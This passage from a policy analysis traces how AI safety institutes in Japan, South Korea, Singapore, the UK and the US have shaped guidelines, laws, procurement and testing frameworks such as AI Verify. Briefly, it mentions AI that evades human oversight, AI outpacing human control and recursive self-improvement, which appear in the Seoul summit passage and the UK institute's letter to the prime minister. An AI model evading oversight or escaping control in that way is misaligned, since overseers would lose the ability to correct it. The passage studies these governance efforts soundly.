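The guidelines for business are an obvious place for the institute's work to reappear, because the ministries keep revising them. Version 1.2 came out in March 2026, 18 months after the institute's first guides. The overview of its annex, in 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), gives a few examples of further reading for companies, including a Japanese guideline on machine learning quality and a NIST playbook, but neither of the institute's guides. The full annex may still list them, though that would be only a mention.

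AISI Japan has also tried to make the guidelines easier to use abroad. In 2024 it released two crosswalks between the guidelines and NIST's framework, one matching their terms and the other comparing their contents. A company that already follows one document can use the crosswalks to see what the other adds, but they do not change what either document recommends.

The annex to the guidelines describes how ten companies and the city of Kobe manage AI. The companies include NEC, Fujitsu, SoftBank, IBM and Ubie, a health technology firm. Their inclusion does not by itself show that they use the institute's guides.

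Ubie does have a connection to the institute's work. In June 2026 two Ubie staff gave a talk, *AISI『ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイド』の策定とその意義* (Inoue and Kazama, 2026), on a guide to evaluating AI safety in healthcare that a healthcare group within the institute had drawn up. One of the speakers also chairs a committee of the Japan Digital Health Alliance, an industry body, and led the writing of the alliance's own guide to generative AI. Industry groups like this could spread the institute's methods to many companies, but could equally help companies bring their preferences to the institute. The healthcare guide is still the institute's own publication. Outside uptake would begin if, for example, the health ministry or a hospital group required suppliers to follow it.

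Some of the most useful evidence comes from two engineers, Taguchi of Ricoh IT Solutions and Itoh of Mitsubishi Electric, who found the evaluation guide hard to apply. In *生成AIを利用するシステムの安全性評価を支援するテスト観点表の提案*, Taguchi and Itoh (2025) proposed a table to help companies write safety tests for generative AI. In their slides, they say that the guide organises the subject but is too broad and abstract for testers to derive specific checks from it. They were judging an edition from before the 2026 revision, which added more examples. Their criticism shows that engineers at large Japanese companies had read the guide and considered using it. It also suggests that a purchasing office would have to do further work to turn the guide's perspectives into conditions that a supplier either meets or fails.

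### Japanese procurement and the AI Promotion Act

AISI Japan wrote the main text of its red-teaming guide for developers and providers, but notes that businesses may consult it when they procure AI systems. A buyer could, for instance, ask a supplier for its final red-teaming report and for proof that it had fixed the most serious flaws.

The government has a suitable instrument for this in its guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI, issued in May 2025 by the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services. Under the guideline, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and officials use checklists to judge suppliers' proposals and draw up contracts. Both of the institute's guides were public by May 2025, so the agency's drafters could have used them.

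The institute deserves more credit if the checklists require suppliers to show results for particular perspectives than if they only refer officials to its guides. Overlap on subjects such as privacy and harmful output would be very weak evidence of its influence, because the guidelines for business already covered them. The strongest evidence would be a tender in which a ministry asked for a test that only the institute had described.

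The institute's methods are less likely to take effect through the AI Promotion Act, which parliament also passed in May 2025. The Act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted that December. It also requires the government to write guidelines consistent with international norms. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act imposes no fines on those that don't.

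The institute could have had some influence on the Act, since it had existed for more than a year when the Act passed. But such a general law is an unlikely place for a testing method. Officials might have argued that voluntary guidance was working and that Japan therefore did not need a stricter law. That would be conceptual influence towards lighter regulation, and evidence of it would most likely be in debates or official papers from early 2025. Any tasks that the national plan gives the institute are a mandate. The guidelines the Act calls for are a more likely route for influence, since their drafters could refer companies to the institute for technical detail.

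### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and most of it took effect on 22 January 2026. The country's AI safety institute had opened only a month before the vote, after legislators had combined earlier bills into one text. It therefore had almost no time to influence the act and no body of research to offer.

The government announced its plan for an AI safety institute around the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the institute was running before the Act passed. The Act gives it a legal basis. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its work: analysing risks, studying policy, developing evaluation methods, researching technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries. It also requires the institute to support the safety duties in Article 32.

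Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Companies responsible for these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the ministry. The article leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, and the minister publishes a notice explaining how companies should carry out the duties.

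The decree puts the threshold at 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate which models this covers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations. This is less than half the Korean threshold but more than four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Korean duty therefore applies to very few companies, probably more of them American than Korean.

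The institute was more than a year old when the decree took effect, and its staff may have advised on the threshold. But the number is weak evidence that they did, because Korean officials could have taken it from any of three American texts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used 10^26 as a threshold for reporting to the government, and California's legislators adopted the same figure in SB 1047 and SB 53.

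The institute's influence is more likely to be found in the notice and the guidelines that explain it. Someone has to decide what counts as an adequate risk assessment, what a company should test and how it should report the results, and Article 12 makes the institute an obvious source of advice on these questions. If the ministry credits the institute with a section of the text, or copies an evaluation method the institute had already published, the institute's work will have passed almost directly into a legal duty. Even then, the method might have an older source, such as the international specification on red teaming that ETRI, the institute's host, is helping to write.

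The penalties are modest. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose fines during a grace period of at least a year. The guidance may therefore matter to companies more because it tells them what the ministry expects than because of the fines.

### Which route leaves better evidence

The Korean route leaves a clearer record of the institute's role than the Japanese one. A reader can trace the duty in Article 32 to the minister's notice, then compare the notice with what the institute had published by that date. In Japan, a method could spread through a purchasing checklist, a supplier's contract and an engineer's own list of tests. Many of these documents are private, and each person who uses the method may change it or leave out the institute's name.

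But the Korean record is better evidence that the institute has a mandate than that its advice persuades anyone. The science ministry both oversees the institute and writes the notice, so it would not be surprising if the notice contained the institute's advice. The Japanese guides are voluntary, so if a ministry made one a condition of purchase, or a company changed its tests after reading one, that would be stronger evidence of the quality of the work. Taguchi and Itoh's paper is valuable for this reason, even though they concluded that they needed something more specific.

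The Korean Act, like California's SB 1047 and Lord Tarassenko's amendment to the British cyber bill, relies on guidance that legislators had not seen. Of the three, only the Korean Act is in force, so readers can now compare each edition of the ministry's notices with the institute's publications.

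## Singapore's AI Verify and its crosswalks to other frameworks

AI Verify is a voluntary Singaporean framework, with free software, for testing AI systems. The government launched it in 2022, two years before Singapore had an AI safety institute, so most of its influence can't be credited to the institute. Officials have also published crosswalks that match AI Verify to American and international frameworks. These tables don't show whether one side borrowed from the other. AI Verify's own wording is better evidence, and it suggests that Singapore did some borrowing.

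### How a company uses it

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) set out the plan for a testing framework in *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates digital industries, developed AI Verify with the PDPC, according to the digital ministry (MDDI)'s launch announcement, *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*. The two agencies consulted companies including DBS Bank, Google, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines.

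The framework has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the well-being of society and the environment. Each principle has a list of process checks, and the AI Verify Foundation's web page *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks in total. Each check gives an outcome to aim for, a process for reaching it and the evidence a company should keep.

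Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Under one transparency check, the bank should tell applicants which factors led to a decision and whether a machine made it. The bank answers yes, no or not applicable, with an explanation if necessary. Its letters to applicants would serve as evidence.

The bank can also run technical tests on its own computers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the original toolkit tested explainability, robustness and fairness. An explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income, contributed to the model's decisions. A fairness test might show that the model wrongly rejects 12% of creditworthy women and 8% of creditworthy men (invented figures). The bank would have to decide whether the gap was acceptable, because AI Verify sets no ethical thresholds and gives no pass or fail mark (Future of Privacy Forum,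 *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*). The toolkit also produces a report that the bank can show to managers or business partners.

### Chatbots and other generative AI

The first toolkit worked only with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as past loans. For applications built on large language models, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched Project Moonshot in May 2024. Moonshot runs benchmarks and helps with red teaming. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example of a benchmark question for Singapore: whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. (It is a Malay dish, so an application that answers "true" fails.)

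IMDA's Starter Kit gives companies voluntary guidelines on which risks to test for and how. An early version covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to malicious prompts. The Foundation now also lists bias in decision-making.

To test for data disclosure, a company connects its application to Moonshot, selects the relevant set of tests and chooses how many prompts to send. Another language model judges the answers, and Moonshot gives a grade from A to E, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*.

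Testing with more prompts gives a more precise estimate of how often an application fails. If an application leaks data in 5 of 100 tests, the 95% confidence interval for its leak rate runs from about 2% to 11%. With 50 leaks in 1,000 tests, the interval narrows to about 4% to 7%. The Foundation recommends reporting such intervals and examining individual failures. However, a confidence interval does not correct for mistakes by the model that judges the answers.

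IMDA and the Foundation tried this kind of testing in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, announced in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). The participants came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions, and from ten industries according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. Every application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model (AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*).

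The pilot's main lessons were about how to test. A hospital can tolerate fewer errors than a customer service desk, so a score that is acceptable for customer service may not be acceptable in a hospital. Connecting a model to a company's databases and other systems also creates new points of failure. Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, an article on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB).

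### One row of the NIST crosswalk

In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each divided into categories. Under GOVERN 2, one of these categories, the right people should be "empowered, responsible, and trained" to deal with AI risks.

In the crosswalk, NIST (2023) lists checks from four AI Verify principles beside GOVERN 2:

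- Security 5.1
- Data Governance 8.1.1 and 8.4
- Accountability 9.1 and 9.3.1
- Human Agency and Oversight 10.1

Under Security 5.1 in the current edition, a company should train its developers, system owners and senior leaders in AI security. Attendance records or certificates can serve as evidence. If the bank has these records, it has met part of GOVERN 2, but they do not show that anyone at the bank has the authority to stop a risky model. The table does not indicate how much of GOVERN 2 each check covers.

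The same check can appear in several rows. The technical tests in AI Verify's toolkit do not appear, because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them with. They can still be used to measure fairness between groups, which NIST suggests doing.

A company should also check which edition it is using. The 2023 crosswalk refers to reproducibility check 3.14, but that section now ends at 3.12. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) matches the newer edition to NIST's Generative AI Profile. It gives only the codes, so a reader needs both of those documents to use it.

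### The ISO crosswalk

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches AI Verify to the controls in Annex A of the standard. For example, it pairs the controls on informing users and reporting incidents with five groups of transparency checks, and the controls on assessing an AI system's impact with checks on safety and social well-being.

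The Foundation claims that companies can use AI Verify to demonstrate alignment with the standard "without onerous cost". This may be true of many controls, but certification also depends on the standard's main clauses, which the crosswalk leaves out. These clauses cover matters such as internal audits and reviews by senior managers. Several of the crosswalk's rows also refer to a twelfth section of AI Verify, on organisational considerations, which is not among the 11 sections in the 2025 edition.

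### What the tables prove

NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024) defines a crosswalk as showing only that two items are related, not how. It also describes a more informative kind of table that specifies whether one item supports, equals or contradicts the other, which the AI Verify crosswalks do not do.

The crosswalks are still useful because they show that the two frameworks can be compared. But a list of related items cannot establish that AI Verify and NIST's framework "are aligned", as IMDA (2023) announced. NIST is more cautious, and warns on its *Crosswalk Documents* page that listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement or mean that either document fully covers the other.

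The difference could matter under Colorado's AI Act. A company that relied on an AI Verify report and a crosswalk for its defence would still have to persuade the court that AI Verify was equivalent to NIST's framework.

The crosswalk tables also don't show whether one framework borrowed from another, because two frameworks written independently could produce the same rows as a framework and its copy. Finding that out requires comparing their dates and wording.

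### What AI Verify took from others

AI Verify's first edition came out eight months before NIST's framework, so it can't have been based on the finished American text. But the 2025 edition, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, repeats at least two passages of NIST's framework nearly word for word. One is about tracking risks that are "difficult to assess using currently available measurement techniques", and the other lists what to document about the design of tests. The 2025 crosswalk also matches the checks containing these passages to actions under the same parts of NIST's framework.

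This is good evidence of uptake, but the source is NIST's older framework, not the US institute. Some of AI Verify's text is imported, even though IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) contrasts Singapore's approach with "importing governance models from the US or Europe". IMDA was describing how Singapore organises its work on AI safety, which may well be distinctive.

The link to the British institute is less certain. Under two of the 2025 safety checks, a company should state its requirements for safeguards, plan the safeguards, and evaluate whether they are sufficient. It should then plan how to reassess them after release and judge whether that plan is sufficient. The five steps in the British institute's principles for evaluating safeguards, published three months earlier, follow the same order. The checks do not cite the British paper, and the sequence is fairly natural for anyone managing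 a risk. But the last step, judging the reassessment plan, is unusual enough to make it more likely than not that Singapore's drafters had read the paper.

### Which body did what

Singapore's institute is a partnership between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre became the designated institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA, the lead government agency, sets baseline policy and deals with foreign institutes, while the centre does technical work with IMDA's help, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*.

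| Date | Event | Body mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AI Verify launched | IMDA and the PDPC |
| June 2023 | Framework and toolkit made open source | IMDA and the Foundation |
| October 2023 | Crosswalk to NIST's framework | IMDA and NIST |
| May 2024 | Institute designated | IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre |
| May 2024 | Moonshot launched | The Foundation |
| June 2024 | Crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 | The Foundation |
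| May 2025 | AI Verify extended to generative AI; second NIST crosswalk | IMDA and the Foundation |
| July 2025 | Assurance sandbox announced | IMDA and the Foundation |
| January 2026 | Starter Kit, version 1.0 | IMDA |
| May 2026 | Accreditation of testers announced | The Foundation |

The documents give the institute little credit for AI Verify. When IMDA (2026) lists the government experts it worked with on the Starter Kit, it mentions Singapore's cyber security and government technology agencies but not the institute. NIST attributes the 2025 crosswalk to IMDA, although it credits a similar Japanese one to Japan's institute. However, IMDA is behind both AI Verify and the institute, so the same officials may work on both, and which body gets the credit is partly a matter of labels.

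The institute's use of the Foundation's work is easier to show. It used Moonshot to test AI agents in several languages in a joint exercise by the International Network. The institute and its Canadian counterpart have also studied whether language models judge answers consistently across languages. This research could improve the Starter Kit, whose tests in Moonshot use such judges. A citation in a later edition would document uptake, though by the institute's own lead agency.

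### Who has taken it up

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance in February 2024, before Singapore designated its AI safety institute. The guide follows the four-part structure of Singapore's 2019 Model AI Governance Framework, so Singapore clearly influenced it, but mainly through work older than AI Verify. The Foundation describes AI Verify as consistent with ASEAN's framework, which is unsurprising given their shared background.

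There is clearer evidence that Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), influenced AI Verify than the reverse. MAS had led the development of Veritas, a set of methods for checking financial firms' AI against principles MAS issued in 2018. In April 2025 the Foundation integrated Veritas into AI Verify so that a bank could run general and financial tests together. MAS opened its own guidelines on AI risk for consultation in November 2025, and a reference to AI Verify in them would be better evidence of influence on the regulator.

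The American crosswalk shows that a foreign government cooperated with Singapore, but not that it adopted AI Verify. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* calls it the first joint mapping either government had completed with another. Japan's institute used Singapore's work more directly in its evaluation guide. Singapore's proposed ISO/IEC testing specification could eventually bring the Foundation's methods to many more countries.

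The published figures on companies mostly measure participation. The pilot involved 33 organisations, and more than 60 companies commented on the Starter Kit. Neither figure measures how many companies routinely use the tests. IMDA may not know how many do, since anyone can download the software and run it privately.

Purchasing may become a stronger channel of influence. In May 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital minister, announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation planned to open the scheme in the third quarter of that year. It will assess firms' testing services against guidelines such as the Starter Kit and accredit them for 12 months. The Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* advises buyers that accreditation does not guarantee an AI system's safety.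 The Starter Kit would have much more influence if a ministry or large company accepted test results only from accredited firms.

The sandbox that succeeded the pilot pairs companies with testers. Unless a participant objects, Singapore's regulators may observe the tests and use what they learn to inform their own requirements. A regulator could therefore change what it requires of companies because of these tests without mentioning AI Verify in the rule it writes.

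## The UK and US institutes' own claims, checked against the record

Both institutes have described their achievements in reviews, strategies and announcements. The British institute's claims are best supported when they are about testing tools, company safeguards and work with other governments. Its claims about decisions inside the British government are mostly impossible to check. The one recent exception is a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted to MPs. The American institute claims less, and much of its writing about policy describes what it aims to do.

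The UK AI Security Institute's list of posts includes four short progress reports from September 2023 to May 2024, mostly about recruitment, partnerships and new research. Longer reviews followed. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, described its work to November 2024. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) listed ten achievements, none of them a law or a code of practice. No 2026 review seems to have appeared yet, but the 2025 review came out on 22 December.

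The nearest American equivalent is a strategy the Biden administration released in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists its three goals as advancing the science, spreading good practice and supporting coordination. Ministers also make claims on the British institute's behalf, most recently in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

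The table shows where the main claims fall on the ladder of evidence. Some claims are well supported but describe something other than influence on policy, as shown in the last column.

| Source and claim | Influence asserted | What would confirm it | What the record contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023: understanding AI's risks "will then inform our regulatory framework for AI" | Findings shape British rules | A British rule that cites a finding | No AI statute, and no known rule of this kind | Claim |
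| Ilott and Leung: tests give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene" | Findings guide decisions | Advice, then a decision based on it | Some results are secret | Claim; cannot be checked |
| Ilott and Leung: "launching an independent, international review of the science of AI safety" | Shared evidence for governments | A law or official report that used the review | California's experts and legislators used it | Documented uptake, with most of the credit due to Bengio's team |
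| Ilott and Leung: "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies" | Summit diplomacy | The commitments and a record of the talks | The commitments are public; the institute's part is unclear | Claim |
| Ilott and Leung: "driving global AI safety standards" | Institute methods enter standards | A standard that uses institute work | Singapore's ISO/IEC proposal names Inspect | Documented uptake, but only in a proposal |
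| Beaumont: tools "used by governments, companies, and academics around the world" | Shared test methods | A foreign government's test report | The US institute used Inspect on DeepSeek V4 | Well supported, but not a rule |
| Beaumont: "multiple exercises and briefings" for officials | Better plans for a crisis | Plans that changed afterwards | None public | Claim; cannot be checked |
| Beaumont: work with developers to "drive concrete mitigations" | Safer products | Companies' accounts of fixes | OpenAI and Anthropic describe some | Well supported, but not policy |
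| AI Security Institute factsheet, 2025: the Trends Report will "be used to inform policy decisions" | Findings shape policy | A policy that cites the report | An outside submission on the cyber bill cites it | Claim |
| Prime Minister's Office: a letter "briefed him on the growing risks" | Advice reaches the prime minister | The letter and his later words | He quoted its conclusion to MPs | Documented use of the argument; no proof of a changed decision |
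| NIST, 2024: "disseminate the practices of AI safety" | Others adopt its guidance | A rule based on the guidance | NIST AI 800-1 stalled as a draft; Japan's institute lists it as a source | Mention, by another institute |
| NIST, 2024: "Support institutions, communities, and coordination around AI safety" | International cooperation | Joint work by several institutes | The network has run joint tests | Well supported, but not a rule |

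Other claims are too vague to disprove. The AI Security Institute lists "Informing policymakers about current and emerging risks from AI" among its activities on its home page, which would be true even if only one official had read one briefing. The UK government promised that the institute would help "to raise standards across the sector", but didn't say which standards or how anyone would measure them.

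### The letter to the prime minister

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was quoting the institute, whose directors had written to him in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated the day before. The directors said they were highly uncertain about this conclusion. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months.

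That day Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

This is the best evidence that the institute influenced a British leader. The advice is public and dated, and Burnham, who received it, repeated its main conclusion as his own reason for concern. The Prime Minister's Office also says that conversations with the institute, among others, led him to that view.

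It is much less clear that the letter changed what Burnham did. A new cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 probably took longer than a day to prepare. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, before the date on the letter, and the Budget had already put another £500 million into AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services. The institute had also talked to him in the preceding days, so its advice may have influenced the plans before its directors wrote the letter. Or Burnham's office may have wanted a letter to publish in support of an announcement that was nearly ready.

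The week before, a cyberattack had also forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

Burnham ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's cyber defences, which he would have had reason to do without the letter. The international plan is closer to the letter's subject, loss of control, but the company leaders could have given him a similar warning. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the same day that his company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer.

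Dated papers on the cabinet committee and the G20 plan could settle the question. The government has also said the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which will provide a more public test. For now the institute only has a mandate to do this work, which would count as uptake if other G20 governments adopted part of the text.

### Sixteen companies at Seoul

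Ilott and Leung used "we" loosely when they wrote about the Seoul summit of May 2024. They first credited "the UK" with co-hosting it, and later said "we secured" the companies' promises to identify, assess and manage AI risks. The institute was part of the science department at the time, so its directors could speak for the government, and "we secured" doesn't show what the institute itself contributed.

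The UK institute's staff may well have helped to write the commitments, since few other British officials had tested a model. Diplomats and ministers in two governments still had to persuade the companies to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI needed less persuasion than most because they had published policies of this kind in 2023. The summit probably made more difference to companies that had no such policies.

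The EU code's drafters later cited the commitments, and the institute can reasonably claim an unknown share of the credit.

At Seoul, 28 international partners agreed that some AI capabilities would be unacceptable without safeguards, including help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Ilott and Leung said the institute was helping "to flesh out specific thresholds" for these capabilities. Beaumont's list of achievements 13 months later includes no such thresholds. The institute would have had good reason to announce an international agreement on them, so the omission suggests that there wasn't one.

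### Safer models and public policy

The factsheet on the Trends Report lists stronger safeguards in companies' models among the government's uses for the findings. Beaumont says that tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses, and that an exercise with Grey Swan, a security company, found 62,000 in AI agents. The 62,000 are probably successful attacks, many of which could exploit the same flaw.

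OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described fixing problems that institute testers found, so this claim has support from outside government, though the companies benefit from being seen to cooperate. The institute's overall effect on the models' safety is harder to determine, because developers were improving their own defences at the same time.

Fixing a model may protect more people than a clause in a code of practice would, but it is influence over a product rather than policy. It would influence policy if, for example, a regulator saw the test results and required similar tests from every developer. Voluntary fixes could also make a law less likely, by giving ministers a reason to think it is unnecessary.

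The factsheet gives some support to this second possibility. In it, the government promised that the Trends Report would inform policy and restated its preference for regulating particular uses of AI over "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". Ministers evidently did not expect the findings to change that preference. The institute claimed less for the report, and Computer Weekly noted that it was careful not to present the findings as policy recommendations.

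### Why the institutes' own accounts lean upward

The British institute has a lot of public money to justify. Mint puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025.

Civil servants also write for their ministers. Neither British review lists any advice that the government rejected, though there has presumably been some. The reviews reflect changes in government policy. In 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan to put the institute on a statutory footing as "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. Ministers had stopped promoting the plan by the time Beaumont wrote, and Beaumont's review praised the institute's narrower remit and did not mention the plan.

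He also wrote that developers kept working with the institute because its tests were rigorous. That may be one reason, but companies also respond to their own government. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to hold back new models, a request that had nothing to do with the quality of the British tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

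Outside praise for the institute often repeats its own claims. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it "highly effective", but their source for the vulnerabilities it found is the science department's annual report. The OECD credits it with work in SC 42 without naming any document. Neither is independent confirmation of the government's own account.

American officials have similar incentives, but what counts as success has changed. The US institute's 2024 strategy rested on the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". Since Lutnick's 2025 instructions, the institute might instead claim credit when another country drops a rule.

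### Why the public record leans downward

The officials most likely to act on a dangerous test result are among the least likely to publish it. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists the institute's partners, including the defence ministry's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community. A new team was to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. If one of these bodies changed its plans after a briefing, the public might never find out. Ilott and Leung said the institute could not publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

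In the United States, even the test reports have become scarcer. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Congress began asking in August why the institute had stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain systems performed. The institute still writes guidance on how others should test. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

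Drafters also remove sources, as they did with the EU code, and the British reviews do not supply the missing information. Neither review mentions the code, although two of the code's vice-chairs had worked on the institute, and Beaumont does not mention California's use of the international report that the institute supports. An institute may not know where its work has been used, or may not want to appear to interfere in another country's laws.

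A missing citation is stronger evidence against influence when influence would probably have left a public trace. To use invented figures, suppose there is an even chance that an institute influenced a decision. If influence on secret security planning would leave a trace 30% of the time, finding none lowers the odds of influence from 1:1 to 0.7:1, a probability of 41%. If influence on a well-documented statute would leave a trace 80% of the time, finding none lowers the odds to 0.2:1, or 17%. The lack of institute citations in California's SB 53 is therefore much stronger evidence against influence than the lack of any from the Cabinet Office. The lack of any public sign that a decision changed after the Mythos evaluation is also weak evidence, because officials may have acted on it privately.

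Publication can also make an institute look more influential than it is. Burnham asked the institute to release a letter that supported his case. A prime minister who disagreed with such a letter could have kept it private, so published advice is probably advice that ministers liked.

### Outside audits

There appears to be no published outside audit of the British institute's effect on policy. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, published an audit of the science department's 2025–26 accounts in July 2026, according to its *Science and innovation*. A financial audit checks whether the accounts are accurate, not whether a minister acted on a test result.

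The department published its first evaluation strategy in 2025 (DSIT, 2025). An evaluation of the institute under that strategy would be useful, but the department would still be judging a body it had created.

The Government Accountability Office and the Commerce Department's inspector general are the obvious auditors of the US institute's effect on policy. Neither has published a well-known study of it, though a lesser-known one may exist.

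Unlike outside researchers, an auditor with security clearance could take a sample of test results, find out which officials received them, and compare plans from before and after. The auditor could also interview officials who received the findings and did nothing, whom an annual review or a search for citations would miss. Even if the cases had to stay secret, the auditor could publish how many decisions had changed.
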